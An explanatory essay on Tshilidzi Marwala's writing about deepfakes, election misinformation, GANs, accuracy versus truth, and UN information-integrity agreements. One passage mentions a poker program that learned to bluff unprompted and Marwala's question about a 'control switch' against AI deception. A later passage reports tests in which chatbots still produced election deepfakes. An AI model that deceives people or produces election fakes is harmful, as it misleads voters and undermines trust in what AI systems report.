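# Tshilidzi Marwala on AI, deepfakes, misinformation and elections

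## Who Marwala is, and his 2020 call for deepfake laws

Tshilidzi Marwala (born 1971) is a South African engineer and artificial intelligence researcher. Since March 2023 he has been Rector of the United Nations University (UNU), a UN research body based in Tokyo, and a UN Under-Secretary-General. He also often writes for newspapers. In October 2020, while running a university in Johannesburg, he published an article on how deepfakes, or AI-made videos, could affect elections. In it he called on South Africa to pass laws aimed specifically at deepfakes.

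Marwala had built the technology himself before he took up the subject. His Cambridge doctorate, from 2000, used neural networks (programs that learn from examples by adjusting large sets of numbers) to identify faults from vibration data. According to United Nations University's *Professor Tshilidzi Marwala*, he became dean of engineering at the University of Johannesburg in 2009 and was its vice-chancellor from January 2018 to February 2023. As vice-chancellor, he made a course in AI compulsory for every student. He was also deputy chair of a presidential commission on the "fourth industrial revolution", a common label for the economic changes that AI and related technologies bring.

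The Rector of United Nations University has a platform and a budget but no power to make law. Under the *UNU Charter* (1973), the UN Secretary-General appoints the Rector with the agreement of the head of UNESCO, normally for five years, renewable once. The Rector directs the university's research and training, hires its staff, sets up advisory bodies and makes agreements with governments and other organisations. The university's job is to do research, teach postgraduates and share what it learns with the UN, scholars and the public. Nothing in the charter lets a Rector bind a government or a technology company, so a parliament would have to pass any deepfake law Marwala wants.

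### The terms

A deepfake is video, audio or an image made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. A cheapfake misleads by ordinary means, such as slowing a clip, cropping it or giving it a false caption. Britt Paris and Joan Donovan coined the term "cheapfake" and argue in *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes* that successful deception has never needed advanced technology.

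Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the motives of the people spreading it. Disinformation is misinformation spread to deceive. CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* describes how a clip in an election campaign can start as disinformation and then spread mostly through people who believe it.

The last term, "liar's dividend", concerns genuine recordings. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron used it in *Deep Fakes* (2019) to name the advantage a person gains by dismissing real evidence as fake, because everyone knows that fakes exist. They noted that these false denials become more believable as the public learns more about deepfakes.

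Something similar had already happened in Gabon. In late 2018, after President Ali Bongo had been out of public view for months, the government released a video of him giving a New Year's address. He looked odd in it, and many people, including the politician Bruno Moubamba, called it a deepfake. A week later soldiers attempted a coup, citing the video's strangeness as proof that something was wrong with the president. Ajder, Patrini and colleagues (2019) report in *The State of Deepfakes* that forensic analysis found no sign of manipulation, and that the government later attributed Bongo's condition to a stroke. A video that was probably genuine therefore helped soldiers justify a coup attempt, though this is not a pure case of the liar's dividend, because nobody was calling the video fake to escape blame.

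### The article of 16 October 2020

The South African news site Daily Maverick published Marwala's article "Allegory of the cave: Beware deepfakes and the manipulation of politics" less than three weeks before the US presidential election. His university reposted it under the headline *South Africa needs laws to deal with deepfakes, writes UJ's Prof Marwala* (2020).

He begins with Donald Trump, whom he correctly expects to lose the 2020 election. He says Trump's earlier victory, which he dates to 2017 although the vote was in November 2016, had help from Facebook, big data, AI and Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that used Facebook data to target voters. Marwala argues that our devices track us, which lets others influence what we buy and how we vote. He writes that one could conclude we are "surrendering our democracy to machines". He gives no evidence of how many votes this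 changed. Targeting is also a different problem from fakery, since a campaign can target voters with true messages. He connects the two only loosely, by listing big data and social networks among the technologies behind deepfakes.

Marwala begins his argument about deepfakes with a book he had just read, Nina Schick's *Deep Fakes: The Coming Infocalypse*. He acknowledges that the underlying technology has good uses, such as filling in the missing parts of damaged statues of Roman emperors. He then cites a figure from the company Sensity that non-consensual pornography made up 96% of deepfake videos online.

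The 96% figure comes from a 2019 count by Ajder and colleagues at Deeptrace, as Sensity was then called. They found 14,678 deepfake videos, nearly double the 7,964 of the previous December. Sites devoted to deepfake pornography held 13,254 of them and mainstream pornography sites another 802. All the people they analysed in the pornographic videos were women, nearly all of them actresses and musicians. The figure is reliable for the videos they counted, but their method was poorly suited to finding election deepfakes. For the non-pornographic share, they looked at YouTube channels that specialised in deepfakes and searched three other video sites for the word "deepfake". A political fake passed off as real was unlikely to have that label.

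Even so, the figure meant that the proven victims of deepfakes in 2020 were women, not electorates. To connect the harm to women with a risk to electorates, Marwala quotes a prediction by the journalist Olivia Goldhill, "Today's sexist weapon is tomorrow's political tool", and supports it with three political videos.

Marwala's first example is a 2019 video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, slowed so that she seemed to slur her words. He writes that the footage was slowed by 25% and that the clip led US intelligence officials to warn about deepfakes in the 2020 campaign. In the second, Barack Obama appears to insult Trump. The third is a pair of advertisements, commissioned by the anti-corruption group RepresentUs, in which Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong-un seem to tell Americans that their democracy is in danger. He also cites ThisPersonDoesNotExist.com, a website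 that produces convincing portraits of people who have never lived. He concludes that there is "an opportunity for these videos to be used to swing elections".

Marwala says South Africa should first understand what deepfakes are, and then the technologies behind them. He then proposes laws that deal specifically with deepfakes, and intelligence services able to develop and deploy technology that limits their spread. He does not say what the offence would be, who would be liable (the maker, the person who shares the clip or the platform), or whether satire would be exempt.

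### How a generative adversarial network works

Marwala attributes deepfakes to the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one neural network makes fakes and another tries to tell them from real data. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method and compared the first network to counterfeiters and the second to the police.

The generator, *G*, takes a list of random numbers, *z*, and turns it into an image, *G(z)*. The detector, *D*, looks at an image and gives the probability that it came from the real collection. Both play for the same score, which the detector tries to raise and the generator tries to lower:

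$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The first term is the detector's average score on real images, and the second is its average score on fakes. A detector that gives real images a 0.99 probability of being real and fakes 0.01 scores about −0.02, close to the maximum of zero. Each mistake lowers the score, and a confident mistake lowers it a lot.

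Training alternates between two steps. First, the computer draws a batch of real images and a batch of fakes and adjusts the detector slightly so that it labels them better. Then it holds the detector fixed, draws fresh random numbers, and adjusts the generator so that the detector rates its images as more likely to be real. Early on, the fakes are so bad that the detector rejects them with near certainty, which leaves the generator with almost no signal about how to improve. Goodfellow and colleagues addressed this by training the generator to maximise log *D(G(z))* instead, which has the same end point but gives a much stronger signal at the start.

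For any fixed generator, they proved, the best possible detector gives an image *x* the probability

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

where *p*<sub>data</sub>(*x*) measures how likely the image is among real ones and *p*<sub>g</sub>(*x*) how likely it is among the generator's. If an image is three times as likely among the real ones, the best answer is 0.75. As the generator improves, the two likelihoods converge, and once they are equal everywhere the best answer is one half for every image. The score is then −log 4, or about −1.39, and neither side can do better. The detector might as well toss a coin.

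Marwala describes the end of training as the moment when the classifier classifies the fakes as real. More precisely, it can no longer tell fakes from genuine images and is equally uncertain about both. He also writes that the competition between the networks "is called game theory", but game theory is the field that studies such contests. The proof that training reaches this point assumes networks of unlimited capacity, so it doesn't guarantee that real networks will get there. A generator that trains too far ahead of its classifier can end up making nearly the same image over and over.

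Diffusion models now produce most AI images and video, and GANs no longer make most deepfakes. A diffusion model learns to remove noise that engineers have added to real pictures. It can then start from pure noise and produce a new picture, without using a detector. Voice clones come from speech models that learn from recordings. Deepfakes began with a 2017 face-swapping program, which gave them their name and used an autoencoder rather than a GAN. An autoencoder is a network that, in this case, compresses one person's face and redraws it as another's.

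Wider access to the tools probably matters more for elections than the change in method. In 2019 Ajder and colleagues found one service that needed 250 photographs of the target and two days of work, though prices elsewhere started at $2.99 a video. CIVICUS now puts the cost to the public at virtually nothing.

### What a deepfake law would have covered

Marwala's leading political example, the Pelosi clip, was real footage that somebody had slowed down. This takes no AI, so the clip was not a deepfake. Paris and Donovan, in work published a year before his article, list slowing footage as a cheapfake technique. A law on AI-made media would not have covered the clip, which drew over 2.2 million views in 48 hours on one Facebook page.

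Facebook had already tried this in January 2020, when it banned certain misleading videos. Raina (2020) reported for Reuters that the company would leave the Pelosi clip up, because the ban covered only videos that AI had generated to show people saying fictional things. Facebook had reduced the clip's distribution and attached warnings after a fact-checker rated it false. Four years later the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews moderation decisions at Facebook's parent company, Meta, found the same gap when it reviewed an edited video of President Biden. The Board called the policy incoherent and objected that it was based on how people make content rather than on the harm the content does. It asked Meta to label manipulated media, whatever the technique, and to stop removing it unless it broke another rule.

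Marwala never drafted a text, and he called the slowed-down Pelosi clip a deepfake, so his law might have been broader than Facebook's rule. But a definition that includes slowed footage also covers ordinary video editing, so the law would need another way to distinguish deceptive edits from harmless ones, such as highlights reels.

His other two examples really were deepfakes, but both were made as warnings, and a flat ban would have outlawed them. The director Jordan Peele made the Obama video to alert people to the danger, according to Fortune's *How Faking Videos Became Easy* (2018). The RepresentUs advertisements included the line "This footage isn't real, but the threat to democracy is", according to Fortune (2020). Chesney and Citron reject a flat ban partly because they fear it would threaten parody and critics of whoever is in office. They think a law that required intent to deceive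 and serious harm would be better, though still risky for political speech. Their constitutional argument is based on American law, but the practical obstacles they list would also hinder a South African court, because the maker may be impossible to identify or may live abroad.

None of the three political videos was a deepfake made to deceive voters, though that doesn't make the worry silly. The Putin video was honestly labelled in 2020, but the label did not stay with it. In April 2023 PolitiFact had to explain that the clip was not real, and EBU Spotlight's *The Putin 'democracy' video* found a copy online with the caption "truth".

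Marwala's proposal about intelligence services has both technical and political problems. Detection was weak at the time. Chesney and Citron quote the forensics expert Hany Farid, who thought conclusive tools were decades away and expected forgers to design their fakes to beat whatever tools existed. GANs work in a similar way, by training a generator to fool a detector. The political problem seems worse, because the government is usually a contestant in an election, and Marwala would have its intelligence services limit the spread of videos they judge to be fake. In Gabon, the disputed video came from the government itself.

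### Machines as judges and election officials

Although the article is about surrendering democracy to machines, Marwala suggests that "we should perhaps start to think seriously" about replacing lawyers, judges and the leaders of Chapter 9 institutions with AI. He cites accusations of bias in South Africa's judiciary and considers AI more rational than people. Machines discriminate just as humans do, he writes, but they are "more correctable" because engineers can give a machine representative data, whereas a prejudiced person needs more than education.

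Chapter 9 of South Africa's constitution sets up the independent bodies that protect its democracy, such as the Auditor-General and the Human Rights Commission. The Electoral Commission is one of them, according to the Department of Justice's *State Institutions Supporting Constitutional Democracy*. It manages elections, must ensure that they are free and fair, and declares the results. If we take Marwala at his word, he was suggesting that AI could run the body that announces who has won. He doesn't mention the commission, and he may well have been thinking only of judges and watchdogs. The constitution would have to change in any case, since it requires commissioners to be "women or men" who are South African citizens.

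The passage shows that in 2020 Marwala feared what campaigners and forgers would do with AI, but did not regard AI itself as a danger to democracy. He was ready to consider giving it public office, though his argument for doing so is thin. His only example is Idemia, a company whose face-scanning algorithms US police use. Two of those algorithms were more likely to confuse black faces than white ones. That is evidence of bias, and he does not report that anyone fixed it. Correction also depends on people who can spot the error and have the authority to act on it. South Africa's National Assembly can vote to remove an electoral commissioner for misconduct or incompetence, but Marwala does not explain who would have that power over a machine.

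## His warnings as UN University Rector about truth, deception and elections

In 2020 Marwala thought deepfakes could swing elections. As Rector he has often written and spoken about AI, but he rarely mentions elections, and his most direct warning about them is two sentences in an October 2024 speech. He has said much more about whether people should believe the output of AI systems.

United Nations University's *UNU Rector* page lists his articles and press coverage, on subjects such as automation and jobs or the data divide between countries. It had 94 items by August 2026. Among the newest are interviews about AI literacy for lawmakers (July 2026) and access to education (September 2026). His 2023 book *Artificial Intelligence, Game Theory and Mechanism Design in Politics* has chapters on social media, cybersecurity and robotics, but no chapter title mentions elections or deepfakes.

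### Elections in his articles and talks

In his first year as Rector, Marwala mentioned deepfakes in a lecture about data on 26 October 2023 at UNU-MERIT, the university's institute in Maastricht. He said that countries in the Global South often lack the data to train AI well, and that synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones) can help fill the gap, though it is less reliable. According to Tammik (2023), in *Insights from UNU Rector Tshilidzi Marwala on the governance of AI*, he added that people can also synthesise data to make deepfakes, "which can be weaponised". Tammik's summary includes no example of this and does not mention elections.

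Six weeks later he gave a public lecture in South Africa, which was less than six months from a general election. In the edited text, *Resistance Is Futile*, Marwala lists people's worries about AI: lost jobs, biased systems, weak privacy, decisions nobody can explain, social isolation and new weapons. He describes GANs, the technology he had blamed in 2020 for deepfakes, as machines that create images, text and music, but he doesn't mention political fakes. He seems more worried that South Africa will be too slow to adopt AI, and asks about "the peril of not embracing AI at all".

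In a Fortune article in January, at the start of the election year, Marwala and Passarelli (2024) called for an International Decade for Data and wrote, "Now is not the time for even more warnings." David Passarelli directs the university's policy research centre. They wanted governments and the UN to act by agreeing on rules for data before the technology got further ahead of them, and were not claiming that the dangers were small.

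More than 50 countries, home to about half the world's population, held elections in 2024. In a message for the International Day of Democracy on 15 September, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that uncontrolled AI could destabilise democracies by spreading disinformation, fuelling hate speech and distorting public opinion through deepfakes, as Mishra reported in *Unchecked AI threatens democracy, warns UN chief*. Guterres also thought AI could help democracy, for instance by teaching people how their political system works.

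Marwala was working on other parts of the UN's AI agenda at the time. On 28 August he had published a United Nations University article, *The UN Is Charting a New Course for Our Technology Future*, about the Global Digital Compact, the agreement on digital cooperation that member states were about to adopt. He discusses three of its principles, on the environment, innovation and sustainable development, and doesn't mention elections, deepfakes or misinformation. He also didn't raise them when he opened an AI event in New York a few days after Guterres's message. According to the transcript from Carnegie Council, the ethics institute that hosted the event, he talked about inclusion, AI literacy and data. Another speaker, Doreen Bogdan-Martin of the UN's telecommunications agency, brought up deepfakes and called them "a big issue".

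In his *ICEGOV Keynote* (2024), given on 2 October at a conference on digital government in South Africa, Marwala said that over 2 billion people would have taken part in elections that year. He warned that, as "we have seen", deepfakes and similar technologies "can undermine the integrity of these processes" and pose "serious threats to global democracy". He concluded that comprehensive rules for AI were essential.

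This is close to what Guterres had said 17 days earlier, though in some ways less specific. Marwala leaves out hate speech and public opinion. He adds a count of voters, which is compatible with Guterres's figure of half the world's population because that figure includes children and people who don't vote. Guterres described what AI could do, whereas Marwala's "we have seen" suggests that the damage had already begun, though he doesn't say where. He could have used a case from South Africa, where he was speaking. The Oxford Internet Institute describes a deepfake of Donald Trump endorsing Jacob Zuma, a former South African president, which Zuma's daughter posted in March 2024.

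He also doesn't say what undermining the "integrity" of an election involves. It could mean that fakes change votes, keep people at home, or make the losers refuse to accept the result. His 2020 prediction was bolder, and it is easier to test because it was about whether a fake would change who wins. It is hard to know what evidence would count against the 2024 version, since an election can lose some of its integrity without any votes changing.

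### Why he says accuracy is not truth

Marwala made his most developed argument about AI and falsehood in *Crucial to never assume that the accuracy of artificial intelligence information equals the truth* (2024), which Daily Maverick published on 17 July and United Nations University reposted the next day. He argues that a model can be accurate, meaning that its predictions match a set of data or an expected outcome well, and still miss the truth. The argument is not about elections.

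Marwala gives the example of an employer whose AI predicts productivity from hours logged, emails sent and tasks completed. Those numbers may all be correct, but an employee close to burnout can look very productive until she collapses, and the model has no data on her health.

Marwala blames the mean squared error (MSE), a common way to score predictions. To calculate it, you take the gap between each prediction and the real value, square it, and average the squares:

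$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2$$

Here *n* is the number of predictions, *y*<sub>i</sub> is an actual value and *ŷ*<sub>i</sub> is the model's prediction of it. Suppose a model uses hours worked to predict that three employees will finish 10, 12 and 20 reports this month, and they actually finish 11, 12 and 18. The gaps are 1, 0 and −2, the squares are 1, 0 and 4, and the MSE is 5/3, or about 1.7, which is a good score. Now suppose the third employee burns out and finishes 5 reports next month, while the model's predictions and her colleagues' results stay the same. Her squared gap is 225, and the MSE rises to about 75.

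Marwala is right that a good score in the first month didn't show how she was. But the MSE didn't cause the problem, and it showed the failure as soon as there was one. The model lacked information about her health, which no other way of scoring its predictions would have supplied.

He also objects that the MSE suits continuous quantities such as temperature, while truth is discrete. He comes from the village of Duthuni, so the statement that he was born in London is false, not partly true. This is a sensible view of truth, but squared error can handle true and false statements too. If we score a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0, a model that gives Duthuni a 90% chance has a squared error of 0.01, and a model that gives London a 90% chance has one of 0.81. Forecasters have used this method, called the Brier score, for decades. Marwala's example of a continuous value is a doctor who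 is 81.3% accurate because she diagnoses 813 of every 1,000 patients correctly, but each of those diagnoses is also either right or wrong.

In his best-known illustration, Marwala asked Google Gemini "Who is Tshianeo Marwala?" It replied that Tshianeo Marwala was a former vice-chancellor of the University of Johannesburg, known for work on artificial intelligence. Tshianeo Marwala was his grandmother, and Gemini had described him instead. He explains that his far larger presence on the internet made the mix-up likely, and he warns that a similar mistake in answering a medical question could kill someone.

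The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't involve the MSE either. The language models behind chatbots learn mainly by predicting the next word in a huge collection of text. Training adjusts them to make that text as probable as possible, a method statisticians call maximum likelihood estimation. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 passages about a Marwala with a first name like these concern the Rector. A model that ignored the difference between the names would be right about 99.9% of those passages but wrong every time somebody asked about the grandmother. Marwala seems to have reached a similar view by October, when United Nations University published his article on how maximum likelihood estimation makes it hard for generative AI to represent rare facts.

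He calls Gemini's answer "highly accurate for Tshilidzi Marwala" but not true. It would be simpler to call it wrong, since he hadn't asked about Tshilidzi. The distinction between accuracy and truth is more useful in his last example, a recruitment tool that Amazon built to rank job applicants. The company trained it on past CVs, mostly from men, and it marked down CVs with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". A tool like that could predict quite accurately whom the company would have hired in the past, but it would still be wrong about who could do the job.

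In a 2025 lecture in Macau, Marwala again challenged the idea that high accuracy means truth, according to United Nations University's *UNU Rector AI Lecture Series II*. In *The "Doubt and Cross-Validate" Protocol* (2026), he was still advising people to question AI's answers.

### Errors, inventions and fakes in an election

Marwala's examples concern AI systems that make mistakes their owners don't want, so they are not a warning about election deepfakes. The employer's model made an error working from too little information. Gemini produced an invented biography, though nobody had prompted it for a falsehood. A deepfake is different because a person chooses the falsehood and uses software to produce it.

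Unintentional errors matter least to voters. If a party's software wrongly predicts which households will vote, the party wastes some leaflets. Such errors matter more if election officials rely on a model, for example to find duplicate names on the voters' roll, because a false match could stop somebody from voting.

A chatbot's made-up answers matter more, since people may ask it when the polls close or what a party stands for. A wrong answer is misinformation even if nobody meant to mislead. Because it appears in a private conversation, journalists and election officials may never see it and correct it. Officials can also mistake AI inventions for fact. South Africa's communications department withdrew its draft national AI policy in April 2026 after the news site News24 reported that the draft contained sources an AI had made up, as Creamer (2026) recounts in *Virtue of necessity*.

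Chatbots have changed since Marwala questioned Gemini in 2024. In October 2025, a reply in Daily Maverick (2025) to another of his articles on the subject objected that his picture of them was outdated. Newer models search the web, run code and connect to outside databases, so they no longer depend only on their training. The objection is fair when it comes to invented facts, since a chatbot that looks up the electoral commission's website does not have to guess the polling hours. Searching would help less with questions about Marwala's grandmother if hardly any web pages mention her, and it can also turn up pages written to deceive.

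Marwala warned about deliberate fakes in 2020 and again in his October 2024 keynote. More accurate models make this problem worse, because a forger wants the politician's face and voice to be as close to the real thing as possible. A good deepfake is arguably the clearest example of accuracy without truth, since it accurately reproduces a person's likeness in an event that never happened, but Marwala doesn't make that connection in his July article.

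Fakes can also do damage after the polls close. A commentary published by the National University of Singapore (NUS) describes a scenario in which AI agents produce endless variations of realistic security-camera footage of corruption and convincing news reports of vote-rigging. This danger is more specific than the one in Marwala's keynote, since the commentary identifies what the fakes would show and the belief they would undermine, which is that the count was honest.

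### Truth and deception in his 2024 book

Marwala devoted a chapter of *The Balancing Problem in the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) to truth and deception. The book treats the governance of AI as a series of trade-offs, and its main tool is the Pareto frontier, the set of options where you cannot improve one result without making another worse. The opening chapter sets out a procedure in which you list the benefits and harms of an AI system, decide how to measure them, make changes that increase at least one benefit without adding to any harm, and measure again. His worked example is making an AI's medical diagnoses easier to understand without making them less accurate.

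Marwala mentions misinformation once in that chapter, when discussing systems that recommend content. He writes that tailoring content to each user needs careful control, or it may shut people into isolated communities or spread "false or misleading information". Like his 2020 complaint about targeted political messages, this concerns how content is distributed, and it applies to cheapfakes and written lies as much as to deepfakes.

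His method would suit a platform that has to choose a filter for fake videos. Suppose filter A removes 60% of fakes and mistakenly removes 1% of genuine clips, while filter B removes 80% of fakes and 5% of genuine clips. Both are on the frontier, because A removes fewer genuine clips and B removes more fakes. Filter C, which removes 70% of fakes and 6% of genuine clips, is not on the frontier, because B is better on both measures. The method rules out C but cannot choose between A and B. Marwala acknowledged in his December 2023 lecture that deciding how much weight to give each goal takes human judgement. During a campaign, every party will have its own view of how many genuine clips it is acceptable to remove.

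Chapter 5 is called "Transparency Versus Truth" and chapter 6 "Truth Versus Deception". Chapter 6 has sections on AI deception, AI truth, and truth versus accuracy, the subject of the July article. It also has a section on a "payoff function", and Marwala's list of symbols includes a "truth function" and a "deception function", so he evidently gives the trade-off a mathematical form. The applications in both chapters are epileptic activity, conflict between states, and finance. No heading in either chapter mentions elections.

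Marwala may have had deceptive machines in mind more than deceptive campaigners who forge videos of candidates. Burger (2023) reported in *AI can help humanity, but data and computing needed* that Marwala's example of deception in the same December 2023 lecture was Aiden, a program that learned in 2007 to bluff at poker without anyone prompting it. He raised the serious question of where the "control switch" was that would stop an AI from bluffing when the consequences for humanity might be existential.

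In the book's acknowledgements, dated August 2024, Marwala writes that he prepared it "using Google Gemini to search for information". The month before, he had published Gemini's false account of his grandmother. He could consistently use a tool he knew made mistakes if somebody checked the results. He thanks his research assistants for collecting data and a proofreader for her work, but he doesn't say how any of them checked Gemini's results.

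## The laws, UN agreements and public habits he proposed

In 2020 Marwala wanted one country's parliament and intelligence services to deal with deepfakes. As Rector he focused first on agreements between governments and, more recently, on the habits of people who use AI. None of his main proposals since 2023 deals specifically with election fakes, so they could affect a forged video of a candidate only indirectly.

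### The Global Digital Compact

In August 2024, a month before UN member states met in New York for the Summit of the Future, Marwala argued for the Global Digital Compact in a Japan Times article that United Nations University reposted. More than 6,000 organisations and other bodies had commented on the draft Compact. He asked governments to close the digital divide and find "new forms of international governance" to deal with technology's possible harms. He didn't list those harms, though they could include election fakes. Above all, he hoped the Compact would help poorer countries develop their own technology and keep their skilled workers.

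Member states adopted the Compact on 22 September. More than ten of them had objected to the text beforehand, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted UN member states*. At the summit, Russia, backed by Belarus, North Korea, Iran, Nicaragua and Syria, tried and failed to insert a paragraph against UN intervention in states' domestic affairs. A binding UN rule on campaign videos would surely meet the same objection, because elections are a domestic matter.

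In the Compact, states committed to supporting independent journalism and media literacy. They also called on technology companies to counter the harms of AI-made content and to tell the public what they are doing about it. The Compact lists labelling, watermarking and "authenticity certification" among the possible measures, in a paragraph quoted by *Information Integrity*, a page from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU. Euronews (2024) noted that states did not specify whether companies should disclose the data they train AI on.

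A watermark is a signal hidden in an AI system's output that software can detect. Platforms can use it to label AI-generated clips, but a forger can avoid this by choosing a video generator that doesn't add watermarks. With authenticity certification, a broadcaster or electoral commission attaches a signed record to its own footage, showing where it came from and any edits made to it. This makes it harder for a politician to dismiss a genuine recording as fake, though it can't expose fakes.

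None of this is binding. The Compact is an annex to a General Assembly resolution. Companies are not parties to it and face no penalty for ignoring it.

In his keynote ten days after the Compact's adoption, Marwala called it a "guiding framework" for governing digital technologies. He had just warned about deepfakes in elections, but he went on to discuss biased data, human rights and the gap between rich and poor countries rather than labels or watermarks. In his account, governments would have to act, but he didn't say what they should do about deepfakes.

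### The Global Principles for Information Integrity

The United Nations (2024) had published much more detailed advice on 24 June, in its Global Principles for Information Integrity. Marwala does not mention these principles in the August article or the keynote, so they should not be counted as his proposals, but they show how the UN's approach would apply to an election fake.

Suppose somebody posts a recording two days before a vote in which an election official's cloned voice tells people in one district that their polling station has closed. If everyone had followed the Principles, the company behind the voice-cloning software would have marked the recording as AI-made. The platform would have assessed the risks its products posed to the election and published the results. It would also label the recording, and if somebody had paid to promote it, users could see who paid, how much, and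 why they were targeted. Political parties would denounce the recording. The government would make sure voters had accurate information and would not shut down the internet. It would restrict speech only where a law allowed it and the restriction was necessary and proportionate.

The United Nations also wants platforms to apply their safety policies consistently to "both human and AI-generated media". The policies would then cover cheapfakes such as the slowed-down Pelosi clip, which a law limited to AI would not cover. But the UN can only recommend that companies and governments adopt the Principles.

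A policy brief for the research centre at Marwala's own university criticises this approach. *Misinformation, Disinformation and the Crisis of Trust in Public Institutions* (Chesterman, 2026) credits the UN with real progress but describes the result as "principles without mechanisms". Simon Chesterman is a law professor at the National University of Singapore, and his views are not official policy at Marwala's university. His main example is access to platforms' data. The UN wants researchers to have it, but hasn't settled who may see which data, for what purpose, under what safeguards and with whose oversight. Without that access, nobody outside the platform could say how many voters heard the fake official.

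Chesterman also points out that platforms often make money from the content most likely to inflame or manipulate people, and that the UN cannot force them to change. The digital-policy site Bot Populi is harsher, calling the Principles "a missed opportunity" and objecting that the UN left companies to re-evaluate their own business models and didn't ask governments to penalise harmful ones. The criticism is mostly fair. The UN reminds states of their duty to prevent and punish human rights abuses by businesses, including through legislation, but doesn't apply that duty specifically to business models.

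More regulation can also be dangerous. Chesterman argues that governments that can't see how falsehoods spread tend to act crudely, with vague "fake news" laws, emergency takedowns or internet shutdowns. Marwala's 2020 proposal was open to this objection because he never defined the offence.

Chesterman would start with a model agreement on researchers' access to data, which governments and platforms could adopt voluntarily. He wants three trials within five years, one of them on elections. Even this modest plan may be too hopeful. He acknowledges that platforms have resisted the EU's legally binding rules on researcher access, so they would probably share even less under a voluntary scheme.

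Marwala doesn't reply to either critic in his 2026 article on questioning AI. He comes closest to answering them in his 2024 book, where he calls for "regulatory oversight that enforces established guidelines" for the ethical use of AI. He evidently didn't think goodwill was enough, but he doesn't say in that passage who would enforce the guidelines or what the penalties would be.

### Removing fakes and removing lawful speech

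Anyone who builds, runs or regulates an AI system could use the trade-off procedure in chapter 1 of the same book. A platform using it on election fakes would count the fakes it removes as a benefit and the lawful clips it removes as a harm. It would also consult users and others affected, check that its changes were legal, and record its reasons.

Some improvements will catch more fakes without restricting more lawful speech. Training a detector on more of a country's languages, for instance, might help it find more fakes and make fewer mistakes. Once the platform has made all such improvements, it has reached the Pareto frontier, where it can catch more fakes only by restricting more lawful speech.

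Marwala gives no figures for detection, so these numbers are invented to show the size of the problem. Suppose people upload 10,000 political clips, 100 of them fake, and a detector is right 95% of the time on both real and fake clips.

- It flags 95 of the 100 fakes and misses 5.
- It also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 genuine clips, which is 495.
- It therefore flags 590 clips, of which 95, or about 16%, are fake.

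A platform that deleted everything the detector flagged would delete about five genuine clips for every fake. Genuine clips are so much more common that even a small error rate among them produces more flags than all the fakes do. If fact-checkers gave the same detector only clips they already found suspicious, and half of those were fake, 95% of its flags would be correct.

The platform could instead raise the confidence level required to flag a clip. Suppose the detector then catches 70 fakes and wrongly flags 99 genuine clips. Compared with the first setting, 396 more genuine clips stay up, about 16 for each of the 25 extra fakes that also stay up.

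The Pareto frontier can't settle the choice between these two settings. For complicated cases Marwala recommends multi-criteria decision analysis, a family of methods for comparing options on several goals at once. In a simple version, the platform gives each kind of mistake a weight and adds up the harm:

$$\text{harm} = w \times \text{fakes missed} + \text{genuine clips removed}$$

Here *w* is the number of wrongly removed clips that are as bad as one missed fake. If *w* is 10, the first setting scores 5 × 10 + 495 = 545 and the stricter one scores 30 × 10 + 99 = 399, so the platform should be strict about what it flags. If *w* is 20, the scores are 595 and 699, so the first setting is better. The right setting depends on *w*, which somebody has to choose.

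The totals also don't show whose clips the platform removes. The score would be the same if 80 of the 99 wrongly removed clips came from one party's supporters. Marwala acknowledges that Pareto efficiency doesn't account for fairness unless somebody adds it as a goal or a constraint. A platform could do so by requiring similar error rates for every party and language. Language matters because AI does badly with languages that are rare in its training data, as Marwala found in his work on Ju/'hoansi, which only tens of thousands of people in southern Africa speak. A deepfake detector could easily have the same weakness.

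Instead of deleting the 590 flagged clips, the platform could have people review them first, which is probably the best use of the detector. Reviewers would have 94% less work than if they checked every clip, and the flagged clips would still include 95 of the 100 fakes.

### The "Doubt and Cross-Validate" protocol

Marwala also emphasises human checking in advice he published on 12 August 2026. He addressed it to everyone who uses AI, from heads of state to people asking a chatbot about a personal decision. He writes that they should treat an AI system like "an exceptionally capable junior analyst", often useful but in need of supervision when the consequences are serious. He says people with the authority to reject the system's advice should check it, and institutions should record the system's errors and learn from them.

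He also sets out questions to ask about four parts of any AI system. He doesn't apply them to elections, but they suit the fake detector well.

| Part of the system | One of Marwala's questions | What it would mean for a detector of election fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Who is missing from the data? | Do the training clips include local languages and recent kinds of fake? |
| Algorithms | How does the system measure uncertainty? | Do reviewers see a probability, or only the word "fake"? |
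| Compute | Who controls the computers it needs? | Could a foreign company withdraw the service during a campaign? |
| Application | What happens when it fails? | Can a candidate get a genuine clip restored before the vote? |

The invented numbers also show why cross-checking is worthwhile. Suppose a second detector, equally accurate, examines the 590 flagged clips. It would flag about 90 of the 95 fakes but only about 25 of the 495 genuine clips, so about 78% of the clips flagged by both detectors would be fake, up from 16%. This works only if the two detectors make different mistakes. If they learned from the same data, they may well make the same mistakes, and the second detector would then add very little.

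The protocol is much less useful to a voter who receives a clip on a phone. Marwala's questions, such as what data trained the system, are for people who know they are using AI, and a good deepfake gives viewers no reason to suspect that AI was involved. Voters can still compare the clip with another source. For example, someone who heard the fake official could look up the polling station on the electoral commission's website.

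Asking a chatbot about the clip would be a poor substitute. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests of popular chatbots that Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center, an American policy institute, ran between February and August 2026. The chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories, but most could not identify AI-made images, audio or video, even those they had made themselves.

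Doubt can do harm too, because it increases the liar's dividend. Marwala similarly warns that "zero trust without technical literacy produces paralysis" and asks for informed scepticism instead. But this scepticism takes time to teach, and public confidence in spotting disinformation is falling in South Africa, according to Polity's *SA local elections will test voters' ability to spot fake news* (2026). People who are less sure of themselves might check more often, or they might give up.

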